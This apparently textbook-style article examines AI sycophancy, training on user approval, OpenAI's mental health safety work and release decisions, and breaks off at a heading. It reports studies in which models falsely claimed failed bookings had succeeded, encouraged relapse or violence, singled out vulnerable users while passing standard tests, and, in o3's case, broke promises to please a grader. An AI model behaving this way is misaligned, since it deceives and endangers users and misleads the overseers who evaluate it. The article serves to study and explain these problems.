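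The researchers tried four kinds of conversation, and harmful behaviour emerged within a few rounds of training. In one, the model tried to book a ticket and got an error that the user could not see. Users tended to rate honest reports of the failure badly, so after training the model often wrote that the booking had succeeded. In therapy-style conversations, it began to encourage users who wanted to return to drugs or violence. It also learned to play down the risks of harmful actions that users were considering, and to endorse their political views, however extreme.

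At first every simulated user was open to this kind of influence, which is unrealistic. The researchers therefore repeated the therapy experiment with only 2 per cent of users giving high ratings to harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise those users from details of their background and encouraged only them, while giving the other 98 per cent suitable advice. This behaviour would barely change an average over all users. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language showed no difference from the original model.

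The same kinds of harm appeared in a second family of models, the largest of which had 27 billion parameters. But the users were still simulated, and the researchers had designed some of them to reward bad advice. The experiment shows that a model trained on approval can learn to find and exploit a small vulnerable group if that group rewards bad advice, but it doesn't measure how many real users do.

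*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tests whether training produces models whose behaviour depends on what earns a reward, even against their developer's wishes. This is hard to measure because a model that does what its developer intends and a model that does whatever scores well will behave identically as long as the scoring rewards what the developer intends. The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, therefore trained two copies of the same model on opposite sets of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One set stated that the automated grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other reversed the two.

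Both copies then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, on a programming task that they could complete only by using it. The researchers ran this test on versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved early and late in a long run of reinforcement learning:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise: documents said the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise: documents said the grader rewards honesty |
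|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 points to 78. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, gave a similar pattern. So did a test of harmless choices of programming style, where the late version followed the grader's supposed taste more than the early one did. The model's preferences among users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law changed comparatively little. The researchers had also checked their method on models they had trained to please a known party, and the method identified the right party in most cases.

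These versions of o3 had no safety training, so they were not the product OpenAI released. The grader in the documents was a program that scores code, not a person, so the result doesn't establish that human ratings have the same effect, although a reward model built from human ratings is also an automated grader. The result does weaken the case for relying on good scores. The late version kept its promise 91 per cent of the time under one set of documents, so a developer who tested only that copy would have thought it honest.

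### What agreeable answers do to people

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) began by measuring how often 11 leading models take the user's side, using 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had decided that the poster was in the wrong in every post selected, but the models sided with the poster in 51 per cent of cases on average.

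The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed their behaviour or disapproved of it. People who got the endorsing chatbot rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale, and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger when people read a reply about an imaginary conflict. Some participants also wrote a message to the other person. Of those who got disapproving advice, 75 per cent apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who got endorsing advice.

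Across the experiments, participants rated the endorsing answers 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality. A developer who trained a model on these ratings would have steered it towards the answers that made participants less willing to apologise.

Users may not realise what they are rating. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) had novices solve technical problems with a more or a less sycophantic chatbot. Most did not notice how sycophancy affected the answers. One user of the more sycophantic version blamed their poor performance on their own uninformed questions. When the less sycophantic chatbot disagreed with another participant's mistaken theory, the participant kept the theory and rated the chatbot as unreliable.

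However, there is good evidence that a sycophantic chatbot does not always push people further the way they already lean. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave about 1,500 Americans a series of decisions drawn from 30 tasks, such as dividing savings between a bank account and shares, or estimating a tax bill. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then either decided alone or talked to a chatbot for a few minutes before deciding. The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, in that 62 per cent of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning. Yet talking to it moved the choices of people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations, and slightly improved accuracy on tasks with a right answer. Of 249 researchers who had predicted the result, 82 per cent expected the choices to move further apart.

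Conlon and Schwardmann also tested a chatbot instructed to be more sycophantic. It brought the two camps together less than the ordinary chatbot did, but they still ended up no further apart than people who had no chatbot.

The two studies' findings can be reconciled because the studies made different comparisons. Cheng and colleagues compared an endorsing chatbot with a disapproving one, and left out a neutral version because participants often read neutral answers as support. Conlon and Schwardmann compared a chatbot with no chatbot. Sycophantic advice could well be worse than frank advice but better than none, since even a flattering answer about a tax bill contains some information about tax. Bias is also easier to correct for in a chatbot's advice about savings than in its verdict on a quarrel between siblings, which is based on only one person's account.

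Longer use may have drawbacks that do not appear in a single conversation. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, ran a three-week trial with 1,364 people. Those in the chatbot groups discussed personal matters every other day with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version. Users of the sycophantic version ended up less satisfied with their real social lives than users of the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). The difference is small, the researchers had labelled the measure exploratory, and the amount of time people spent with others did not change. Still, this is one of the few results here about people's lives outside their conversations with a chatbot.

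### How strongly approval favours flattery

In another study by Ibrahim and colleagues, 500 people tried all three versions without labels, and 54.6 per cent chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who did were more likely to say it understood them best, while those who chose the challenging version were more likely to give objective advice as their reason.

Conlon and Schwardmann found the opposite when they made a chatbot more sycophantic. Participants rated it less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary version, probably because the ordinary version was already agreeable, so more flattery had no benefit.

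*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) provides some support for this. It compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini with different instructions: an "objective" version told to put accuracy before agreement while staying respectful, a mildly sycophantic version, a strongly sycophantic version, and a baseline with no special instructions. When a simulated user repeatedly pushed for a wrong answer, the objective version ended up correct 81.9 per cent of the time, the baseline 59.6 per cent and the strongly sycophantic version 8.7 per cent. In a separate study, 200 people each discussed policy questions with one of the four versions. They rated their satisfaction with the objective version at 3.76 out of 5, compared with 4.41 for the baseline, and also rated the objective version lower on respect and trust. The two sycophantic versions scored about the same as the baseline.

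If these ratings are typical, training on approval would make today's models hard to improve, because users would give any franker version lower ratings. It would not necessarily make the models ever more flattering. But the accuracy figures and the ratings come from different tasks, so nobody in the study rated a wrong answer above a right one. The instructions also changed tone and content together, so people may have objected more to the tone of the disagreement than to the disagreement itself.

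None of these experiments tested a model trained on the participants' own ratings. The researchers decided how agreeable each chatbot would be, then measured its effects. Separate findings make it plausible that training on ratings makes a model more sycophantic, and that a more sycophantic model leaves users worse off, but no trial has tested the whole sequence.

### Proposed remedies

The simplest remedy is to give approval less weight. In the mushroom app example, any weight below a quarter would work. But the developer has to know the gaps in quality and approval to find that threshold, and it will differ between questions about recipes and poison.

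Williams and colleagues tried two ways of reducing harmful behaviour during training. First they mixed in standard safety data, up to 75 per cent of the total. This reduced harmful behaviour only a little, but it improved the model's results on safety tests, which made the problem harder to detect. Then they used another language model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data. This often helped. In the booking task, however, an honest report of an error still earned a bad rating. With false claims of success filtered out, the model learned to talk users out of travelling instead, for example by raising doubts about the weather.

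Instructions can make an existing model franker without retraining. Naveed and Fain's objective version was much more resistant to pressure than the baseline and scored almost the same on neutral general-knowledge questions (53.0 against 54.3 per cent). But it received lower ratings, which might lead a company that judges its products by satisfaction to reverse the change. A warmer tone might recover some approval, but it is unlikely to remedy sycophancy by itself, because Cheng and colleagues found that flattering answers affected people's judgement about as much in a warm, human style as in a machine-like one.

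Another proposal is to warn users that a chatbot may be sycophantic. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) simulated perfectly rational users who talk to a sycophantic chatbot and grow increasingly confident in a false belief. Simulated users who knew the chatbot might be sycophantic fell into this spiral much less often, but some still did. Real people are not perfectly rational, and in one of the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants who thought the advice came from an AI system trusted it less than those who thought it came from a person, but were influenced just as much.

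Developers could also collect better judgements, for example by asking raters to mark which part of an answer is wrong. Frik and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which combining several kinds of feedback gave the best results. Cheng and colleagues want developers to train for long-term outcomes as well as immediate satisfaction. The mushroom app could ask for a rating a week after the meal, when users know more about whether the advice was good. Delayed ratings would be fewer, and they would also be biased, because someone who ate a doubtful mushroom and did not get ill would probably give the agreeable answer five stars.

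## Having clinicians define safe responses to people in distress

Someone who is suicidal or losing touch with reality may give a high rating to an answer that makes things worse. Instead of relying on users' ratings, a developer can ask clinicians what a good answer looks like and train the model to produce it. OpenAI did this for ChatGPT's default model, a version of GPT-5, in an update released on 3 October 2025. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the company worked with more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners, and that answers falling short of its standard became 65 to 80 per cent less common.

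### From a definition of harm to a changed model

The work had five steps, the first of which was to define the problem. OpenAI settled on three areas: psychosis and mania, self-harm and suicide, and emotional reliance, meaning signs that a user is becoming attached to the model at the expense of real relationships, wellbeing or obligations. It chose psychosis and mania because they are relatively common emergencies with intense symptoms. It believed its existing work on suicide already covered the most acute form of depression.

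In the second step, OpenAI started measuring, using test conversations, data from real ones and research on users. It wrote detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, describing the features of sensitive conversations and the desired and undesired answers to them. It used these guides to train and score the model. In one published example, a user believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. The desired answer acknowledges the fear, states plainly that no aircraft can do this, offers calming exercises, and suggests talking to a friend, a doctor or a crisis line.

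Outside clinicians then checked the definitions. The 170 who took part came from OpenAI's Global Physician Network, a pool of nearly 300 doctors and psychologists who have practised in 60 countries. Each did at least one of four jobs: writing ideal answers, analysing the model's answers, rating the safety of answers from different models, or giving general advice. Their role was consultative, since OpenAI's account gives them no vote on what to release.

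In the fourth step, OpenAI trained the model further and changed the product by expanding access to crisis hotlines, moving sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones, and adding reminders to take breaks during long sessions. Finally, it measured the answers again.

### Three kinds of figure

OpenAI published three sets of results. The first estimates how much less often the new model gave non-compliant answers to real users than the 15 August version of GPT-5 did. For the second, psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 answers and compared the new model with older ones, including GPT-4o, the previous default. The third comes from automated tests in which another language model graded more than 1,000 deliberately difficult conversations in each area.

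| Area | Fall in non-compliant answers in live traffic, against August GPT-5 | Fall in undesired answers according to clinicians, against GPT-4o | Automated compliance score on hard cases, August to October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis and mania | 65% | 39% (677 answers) | 27% to 92% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 52% (630 answers) | 77% to 91% |
| Emotional reliance | about 80% | 42% (507 answers) | 50% to 97% |

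For psychosis and mania, the automated tests show a much larger improvement than the clinicians' assessments do. The failure rate in those tests fell from 73 to 8 per cent, a drop of 89 per cent, whereas the clinicians found 39 per cent fewer undesired answers. The different starting models may explain part of the gap. The choice of test cases probably explains some of it too. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company built these tests around cases that its existing models handled badly. If two equally good models each fail on a random 10 per cent of conversations, then on a test made only of the first model's failures, the first scores 0 and the second about 90 per cent.

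The two methods agree more closely on self-harm and suicide. Failures fell by about 61 per cent in the automated tests, and clinicians reported a 52 per cent fall. OpenAI estimates that its latest models remained over 95 per cent reliable in a new set of long conversations, where earlier safeguards had tended to weaken. But the company released other safeguards alongside the new model, so the 65 per cent improvement in live traffic may not be due to the clinicians' definitions alone.

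Responses to emotional reliance had the largest estimated improvement in live traffic, but clinicians again found a much smaller improvement than automated tests did. Clinicians saw 42 per cent fewer undesired answers, while failures in the automated tests fell by 94 per cent.

All the percentages in the live-traffic and clinician columns are relative. heise online's *ChatGPT*, a news report, took the 65 to 80 per cent reduction to mean that more than 20 per cent of answers still fell short. If 10 in every 1,000 answers fell short before the update, a 65 per cent reduction would leave 3.5 in 1,000. OpenAI did not publish the starting rate, so readers cannot work out how many answers still fall short. The same applies to the clinicians' comparison. If they disliked half of GPT-4o's answers on psychosis, a 39 per cent fall would mean they still disliked about 30 per cent of the new model's.

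### When clinicians disagree

Pairs of clinicians agreed on whether an answer was desirable 71 to 77 per cent of the time, which OpenAI calls "fair" agreement. Some of that agreement would happen by chance. If two raters each marked a random 30 per cent of answers as undesirable, they would agree on 58 per cent of all answers (0.7² + 0.3²).

The clinicians' judgement is still useful, since they may agree on the most dangerous answers and differ over tone. But a model needs one policy, so the taxonomy has to settle questions that divide the profession. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* notes that there is little agreement even on what a chatbot should do when a user mentions self-harm, because people can easily ignore a hotline number. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Platformer that a button for messaging an emergency contact might work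 better, and that the company needed to do much more work with experts on the question.

### Counting rare conversations

OpenAI estimates that 0.07 per cent of users active in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15 per cent have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15 per cent show signs of heightened emotional attachment. Platformer calculated that, with 800 million weekly users, this amounts to 560,000 people in the first group and 1.2 million in each of the others. Some people belong to more than one group.

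Signs of psychosis or mania appear in only about 1 in 10,000 messages, so even a good detector will raise mostly false alarms. Suppose it catches 90 per cent of these messages and wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 of the rest. In a million messages, it will find 90 of the 100 real cases and flag about 1,000 harmless ones. OpenAI acknowledges the problem and accepts some false alarms to miss fewer real cases.

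A before-and-after comparison can be reliable despite false alarms if they make up the same share of flagged messages both times. It becomes unreliable if the detector changes or users start writing differently. A new style of answer could itself change how users write, for example by making some people stop confiding in the model.

The rarity of these conversations is also why OpenAI uses artificial tests. A sample of ordinary traffic would contain too few of them to measure precisely, and an easy test would soon produce near-perfect scores that could not show further progress. These are good reasons to use such tests to guide development, but OpenAI clearly says that error rates on its hard cases do not represent normal use, so the scores don't measure how safe the models are there.

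### Whose standard the model met

OpenAI wrote the standard, trained the model to meet it and measured the result. Members of the same physician network wrote ideal answers and rated the model's answers, so the raters may have favoured a style that their own group had taught the model. OpenAI does not report whether the raters knew which model had written each answer.

Another group can reasonably set a different standard. In OpenAI's example answer about emotional reliance, the model tells a user who prefers AI to people that human contact matters, then asks what makes talking to the model feel better. Platformer's columnist thought this was a strange way to reduce dependence. In *GPT 5.5*, the blogger thezvi makes a broader complaint about OpenAI's later mental health scores, which measure only whether an answer broke the company's policy.

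An outside standard would make testing more independent. Practising clinicians, suicide prevention experts and AI developers together designed *VERA-MH* (2026), a test of how chatbots respond to suicidal thoughts, and have applied it to models from four main providers. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), clinicians also rated 90 simulated conversations to check the automated judges' ratings.

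### Later versions of ChatGPT

OpenAI added psychosis, mania and emotional reliance to the standard tests it runs on new models. In November 2025, OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reported that the next default model, GPT-5.1 Instant, failed more of the hard cases than the October model. The failure rate rose from 5.6 to 11.7 per cent for mental health and from 1.4 to 5.5 per cent for emotional reliance, though the new model still did far better than the August model.

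Early A/B tests on live traffic suggested a slight improvement for mental health and a decline for emotional reliance, but with wide error bars. For GPT-5.1 Thinking, a version that reasons for longer, the emotional reliance score fell slightly on the hard cases, while live measurements showed an improvement with high statistical confidence. OpenAI explains that the hard cases are closer to a worst case, often very long conversations that already contain bad answers from older models. A model could plausibly improve for most users and get worse in those conversations.

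The tests also changed. The same August model scored 50.7 per cent for emotional reliance in the October document and 68.8 per cent in the November one.

By May 2026 OpenAI had switched to testing its models with simulated users who respond to what the model writes. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 Instant scored 99.9 per cent for mental health, 96.3 for emotional reliance and 91.3 for self-harm. For self-harm, GPT-5.2 Instant had scored 97.6 and GPT-5.3 Instant 92.4, so the failure rate more than tripled over two releases. OpenAI describes the new model's results as largely comparable to those of GPT-5.3 Instant. Both older models had already scored 100 per cent for mental health, so the new test could not show further progress there.

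OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes short, temporary notes about signs of danger in earlier conversations, which the model can use when a later request looks harmless on its own. Clinicians advised on when to create a note and how long to rely on it. In internal tests spanning several conversations, the notes improved safe responses by 39 per cent in suicide and self-harm cases. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports further gains on conversations in which no single message reveals the danger, but warns that scores from different system cards are generally not comparable.

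### Tests by outsiders

Independent testing just before the update confirmed OpenAI's view that there was a serious problem to fix. *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts* tested three versions of ChatGPT with 79 psychotic and 79 ordinary prompts on 28 and 29 August 2025. Clinicians rated the answers without knowing which version had produced them. The odds of an inappropriate answer were about 9 times as high for psychotic prompts as for ordinary ones with GPT-5, 14 times with GPT-4o and 43 times with the free version.

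Later tests mostly support the claim that OpenAI's models got better at recognising delusions. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) sent 15 models the same 30 messages, one a day, from an invented user who was gradually becoming psychotic. GPT-4o first described the situation in clinical terms on day 22, while GPT-5.1 Instant did so on day 7. 404 Media reported on another study, with conversations of more than 100 turns, in which GPT-4o was among the riskiest models and GPT-5.2 among the safest.

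However, neither GPT-5.1 model in the study by Sterna and colleagues ever advised the user to step away from the chatbot, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 did so on 23 of the 30 days. The researchers count GPT-5.1's behaviour as a failure to protect the user, but they also criticise Claude Haiku 4.5 for treating the user as ill and withdrawing as early as day 3. OpenAI's example answer about the thought-stealing aircraft ends by inviting the user to keep talking, so a model could follow it perfectly and still fail the researchers' test of whether it advises the user to step away.

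Results on suicide and self-harm are more mixed. In *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025), GPT-5 did best of four models, and 91.9 per cent of its answers in suicide scenarios improved the situation. *Beyond Simulations* (2026) found that GPT-5 gave harmful answers to 12 per cent of self-harm and suicide prompts, compared with 44 per cent for GPT-5.1 and 29 per cent for GPT-5.2. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-5.1 Instant had done slightly better on self-harm than the October model, though the two sets of tests may have used different variants.

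*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) tested the public versions of several products for Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government body. Simulated users in a suicidal crisis held 960 conversations of 20 turns each. GPT-5.5 was in the safest group, averaging 2.1 harmful behaviours per conversation, compared with 12.0 to 17.4 for the companion apps Character.AI and Replika, but 48.3 per cent of GPT-5.5's conversations still contained at least one harmful behaviour. Six experts reviewed the definitions of harmful behaviour, but an OpenAI model, GPT-5.4, judged the conversations.

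The 48.3 per cent figure conflicts less with OpenAI's scores than it appears to, because OpenAI counts messages and Liao and colleagues count conversations. If a model answers 96.8 per cent of messages acceptably and its errors are independent, about 48 per cent of 20-message conversations will contain at least one error (1 − 0.968^20). A single error may matter more to a person in crisis than 19 acceptable answers.

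### What happened to users

All of these tests measure the AI's answers, and most of the people in them are simulated. Evidence about real users is limited. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* found seven articles on "AI psychosis", meaning delusions that a chatbot may have triggered or worsened. Six were conceptual, and the seventh tested chatbots on invented cases.

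Lawsuits describe real people, but they contain allegations rather than findings. In CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*, a mother who is suing OpenAI alleges that the chatbot's design led to her daughter's death. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits in October 2026, one over the death of a 15-year-old. Even if the allegations are true, a harmful conversation with an older model such as GPT-4o would reveal little about whether the October update worked.

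*Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* comes closer to measuring harm by searching patients' health records for psychosis that conversations with AI had made worse. Such cases were most common among people in their first episode, and many occurred after the release of GPT-4o, though the researchers say their design cannot establish that the model was the cause. They estimate a prevalence of 0.013 per cent and say this is consistent with OpenAI's figures, including the 0.01 per cent of messages with possible signs of psychosis or mania. But one figure is a share of patients and the other a share of messages, so the similarity may be a coincidence. Doctors also record only what they ask about or what patients mention. The researchers want future studies to follow patients over time and include their chat logs, which could show whether people who received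 better answers also fared better.

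## Using several measures to decide whether to release

Shortly before a release, a team usually has conflicting test results. A new version of the mushroom app may name more species correctly but miss more of the deadly ones, and users may prefer it while the mycologists don't. The decision to release depends partly on the model and partly on what the team chose to measure and how it combines the results.

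### Choosing the measures

The team needs a measure of benefit, because otherwise an app that refuses to name anything would score best. It also needs a separate measure for each foreseeable harm, and can start with the list of people the system could harm, which it drew up while studying users. For each entry, the team should have either a number or a written reason why there isn't one.

| What the team wants to know | Possible measure for the mushroom app | How it can mislead |
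|---|---|---|
| Benefit | Share of edible finds that the app names correctly | Test photographs may be clearer than users' own |
| Each foreseeable harm | Share of deadly species that trigger a warning | It covers only the harms on the list |
| Differences between groups | The same two figures for each region and type of phone | Small groups give unreliable figures |
| User behaviour | Share of testers who say they would eat a misnamed mushroom | People may be more careful when someone is watching |
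| Expert judgement | Mycologists' comments after a day with the app | Comments are hard to compare between versions |

The team can rerun the first two measures overnight on stored photographs. Watching users shows more directly whether the app could lead to injury, though it takes much longer and is therefore tempting to skip. If the app misnames a death cap and every tester throws the mushroom away anyway, the error matters less than it would appear from recall alone. Expert judgement is the least precise of the five measures, but it can reveal a problem that nobody thought to list.

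It also helps to write down a passing score for each measure before anyone sees the results. Otherwise, people who have worked on a model for months can nearly always find a reason why its score is good enough.

### Weighted averages and blocking tests

One way to combine the measures is to give each a weight and add them up. Suppose the mushroom team cares most about usefulness:

| Measure | Weight | Old version | New version |
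|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | 0.5 | 70 | 85 |
| Overall accuracy | 0.3 | 92 | 94 |
| Recall on deadly species | 0.2 | 95 | 80 |
| Weighted average | | 81.6 | 86.7 |

The new version scores about five points higher, although it misses 20 of every 100 deadly mushrooms and the old one misses 5. With these weights, a gain of 0.4 points in usefulness makes up for a loss of one point in recall. Few people would agree to that trade if asked directly, but it follows from weights that may have seemed sensible when they were chosen.

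The team could give recall more weight. If the other two weights stay in a five-to-three ratio, the old version scores higher once recall has more than about 40 per cent of the total weight. But a large enough gain in usefulness could still outweigh the missed death caps.

Failing a blocking test stops a release, whatever the other results show. If the team requires 95 per cent recall on deadly species, a new version with lower recall fails, however useful it is. Blocking tests suit severe harms such as poisoning, especially when the people harmed are not the ones who benefit from the convenience.

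When a test is small, whether a version meets the pass mark is partly a matter of luck. If the team has only 20 photographs of deadly species and requires 19 correct warnings, a version with a true recall of 95 per cent will fail about 26 per cent of the time, and one with a true recall of 85 per cent will pass about 18 per cent of the time. With 400 photographs and the same 95 per cent pass mark, the version with 85 per cent recall would almost never pass, but the version with 95 per cent recall would fail nearly half the time because its true recall is exactly at the pass mark. Lowering the pass mark to 92 per cent would make both mistakes rare in a test of that size.

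A blocking test can also keep people on a worse product. If the version already in use has 90 per cent recall and the new one has 94, a 95 per cent threshold leaves users with the more dangerous app. A team should therefore compare a new version with the current one as well as with a fixed standard. It could reasonably use blocking tests for a few severe harms, and a weighted average only to choose among versions that pass them all.

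### When the average improves and a group loses

An average over all users can improve while some of them get a worse product. Suppose the old app makes errors for 6 per cent of users in every region. The new one makes errors for 9.5 per cent of users in a region that supplied few training photographs, where a tenth of users live, and for 4.5 per cent of everyone else. The new average is

0.1 × 9.5% + 0.9 × 4.5% = 5%

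so the headline figure improves from 6 to 5 per cent. Among 10,000 users, 1,000 of them in the neglected region, the errors change as follows:

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected region | 60 | 95 |
| Everyone else | 540 | 405 |
| Total | 600 | 500 |

A disaggregated metric, reported separately for each group, shows the loss, but the team still has to decide whether to release. The new version spares 135 people an error but causes 35 more errors in the neglected region. It would pass a rule that no group's error rate may exceed 10 per cent, but fail a rule that no group's rate may rise by more than one percentage point. The team could also release the new version everywhere else and keep the old one in that region until it has more photographs. This is often the best option when the app can detect its users' location.

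Small groups are hard to measure. The team needs roughly 900 test cases from the region for each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 6 to 9.5 per cent at the usual 5 per cent significance threshold. If it samples users at random, it must collect about 9,000 cases per version to get that many from the region, so recruiting extra testers there is much cheaper.

A team also cannot check every possible group. Five regions, five kinds of phone, five age bands and five levels of experience give 625 combinations, so 10,000 test cases would leave 16 for each. The team has to choose groups where it has some reason to expect trouble, such as a shortage of training data.

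### Too many checks

Adding measures and groups also adds false alarms. Suppose a new version is no worse than the old one in any respect, and the team runs 20 independent checks, each with a 5 per cent chance of showing a decline by luck. The chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%

A team will rarely release anything if it stops for every alarm. The worse risk is that it gets used to false alarms and explains away a real one.

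The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error rate by the number of checks. Each of the 20 checks then has a false-alarm rate of 0.25 per cent, and the chance of at least one false alarm falls to about 5 per cent. But a check that had an 80 per cent chance of catching a real decline of a given size now has only about a 37 per cent chance.

Repeating any failed check on fresh test cases, and acting only if it fails again, usually works better. The chance that a sound version fails the same check twice is again 0.25 per cent (0.05²), but the chance of detecting a real decline is now 64 per cent (0.8²). A sound version needs only about one repeat on average, so the extra work is modest.

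The team has to set the number of repeats in advance. If it repeats a failed check until it gets a pass, a version with that same real decline has a 67 per cent chance of passing within five attempts. For the deadliest errors, it may be better to make no correction and accept the false alarms, since a week's delay does much less harm than a death.

### Goodhart's law

All these calculations assume that a measure keeps its meaning while people use it. Charles Goodhart, a British economist, observed in the 1970s that statistical regularities tend to break down when governments use them to control the economy. The general version, now called Goodhart's law, is that a measure stops measuring well once it becomes a target.

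Suppose the mushroom team measures caution by the percentage of answers that include a warning. At first the model adds a warning mainly when a photograph is doubtful, so the percentage is a fair measure. The team then trains the model to raise it. The model can do this most easily by attaching the same warning to every answer, even those about supermarket button mushrooms. The percentage reaches 100, but users learn to skip the warning.

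A weaker form of the problem appears without any training, when a team picks the highest-scoring of many candidates. If ten versions are equally good and the test has a random error with a standard deviation of one point, the top score will be about 1.5 points too high on average. Testing the winner again on fresh cases gives an unbiased estimate.

Having several measures helps only if they fail for different reasons. Suppose a team has five measures, each of which misses a fifth of serious problems. If the misses are independent, all five will miss about one serious problem in 3,000 (0.2^5). Now suppose that users enjoy a tenth of serious problems, and that all five measures miss these because they depend on users' approval. Each measure can still miss a fifth of serious problems overall, so this set looks as thorough as the first, but all five will miss about one serious problem in ten.

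To stop its tests from becoming targets, a team can keep some of them out of training and seek evidence from a different source, such as experts who know the right answer. It also has to replace tests from time to time, because even a test that never enters training becomes a target if the team keeps adjusting the model until it passes.

### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

OpenAI ran into most of these problems at once with an update to GPT-4o. In a post-mortem on 2 May 2025, OpenAI described how the update had passed its review. It had already released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, all focused on personality and helpfulness. OpenAI builds such an update by testing many small changes separately, then combining them into one model.

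This update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which can favour agreeable answers. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company also saw cases where ChatGPT's memory of a user made the sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that memory generally has this effect.

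Testing changes separately can easily miss a fault they cause together. In the earlier example of a frank and an agreeable answer about a mushroom, the agreeable one won once approval had more than a quarter of the weight. Two changes that each gave approval 15 per cent of the weight would pass separate tests, but together they would take it past a quarter and the agreeable answer would win.

The finished model then went through several kinds of review. It generally looked good in offline evaluations, which test a model's chat and personality as well as its answers to stored questions on subjects such as mathematics and coding. In a small A/B test, users who got the new version seemed to like it. Experienced staff also talked to the model at length. Some were worried about its change of tone and style, and some said it "felt" slightly off, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy.

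OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process, although its staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time. It was researching related subjects, such as emotional reliance, but had not made that work part of the review. The tests that could block a launch mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI also measured hallucination (invented facts) and deception, but mainly to track progress over time, so a bad result would not necessarily have stopped a launch.

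That left the company to choose between good numbers and a few people's unease. It chose the numbers and launched.

- **Thursday 24 April:** OpenAI began sending the update to users, and finished the next day.
- **Sunday 27 April:** After two days of monitoring, it was clear that the model was behaving badly. It was validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions as well as flattering people. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation, to limit the damage.
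- **Monday 28 April:** OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI said that launching the model was "the wrong call". Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, estimates that the company had hundreds of signals to check before release, and argues that engineers naturally trust what they can measure over a gut feeling. He also thinks the new reward was too easy to exploit, because reinforcement learning with several rewards tends to increase whichever is easiest to raise. Lambert blames an error in training and evaluation, which fits OpenAI's account, and disagrees with some respected people in the field who suspected that OpenAI had made the model flattering on purpose.

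The overlap between OpenAI's signals mattered more than their number. OpenAI trained the model partly on thumbs-up clicks, and its A/B tests also measure thumbs-up clicks, along with users' preferences between two answers and patterns of use. If people like a flattering model at least as much as a sound one, a good A/B result is no evidence against flattery. The testers' unease was probably the best evidence OpenAI had about whether the model was flattering users.

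It is harder to say how much weight the testers' unease deserved. Suppose, for illustration, that one update in ten has a serious fault of behaviour, and that testers feel uneasy about 60 per cent of the faulty updates and 20 per cent of the sound ones. An update that makes them uneasy then has a 25 per cent chance of a serious fault (0.06 out of 0.24), up from 10 per cent. Three out of four such worries would be groundless, so OpenAI's choice was not absurd. But launching straight away was still a mistake, because a one-in-four chance of a serious fault in a product with hundreds of millions of users justifies a few days' delay. In that time the testers could have written 50 messages in which the user was plainly wrong and counted how often the old and new models agreed.

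OpenAI promised to consider blocking a launch over problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality, even if the evidence came from indirect measures or testers' opinions and A/B results looked good. It said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give hands-on testing more weight, improve its offline and A/B tests, and check more thoroughly whether models follow its published rules for their behaviour. It also planned to let volunteers try some releases early. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle, and it promised to announce even small updates in future and explain their known limits.

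These promises did not specify how bad a result must be to block a release, and a measure will not block one until someone sets a threshold and keeps to it. In November 2025, for example, OpenAI released GPT-5.1 Instant although it had done worse than its predecessor on the hard cases for emotional reliance.

### How OpenAI decides in 2026

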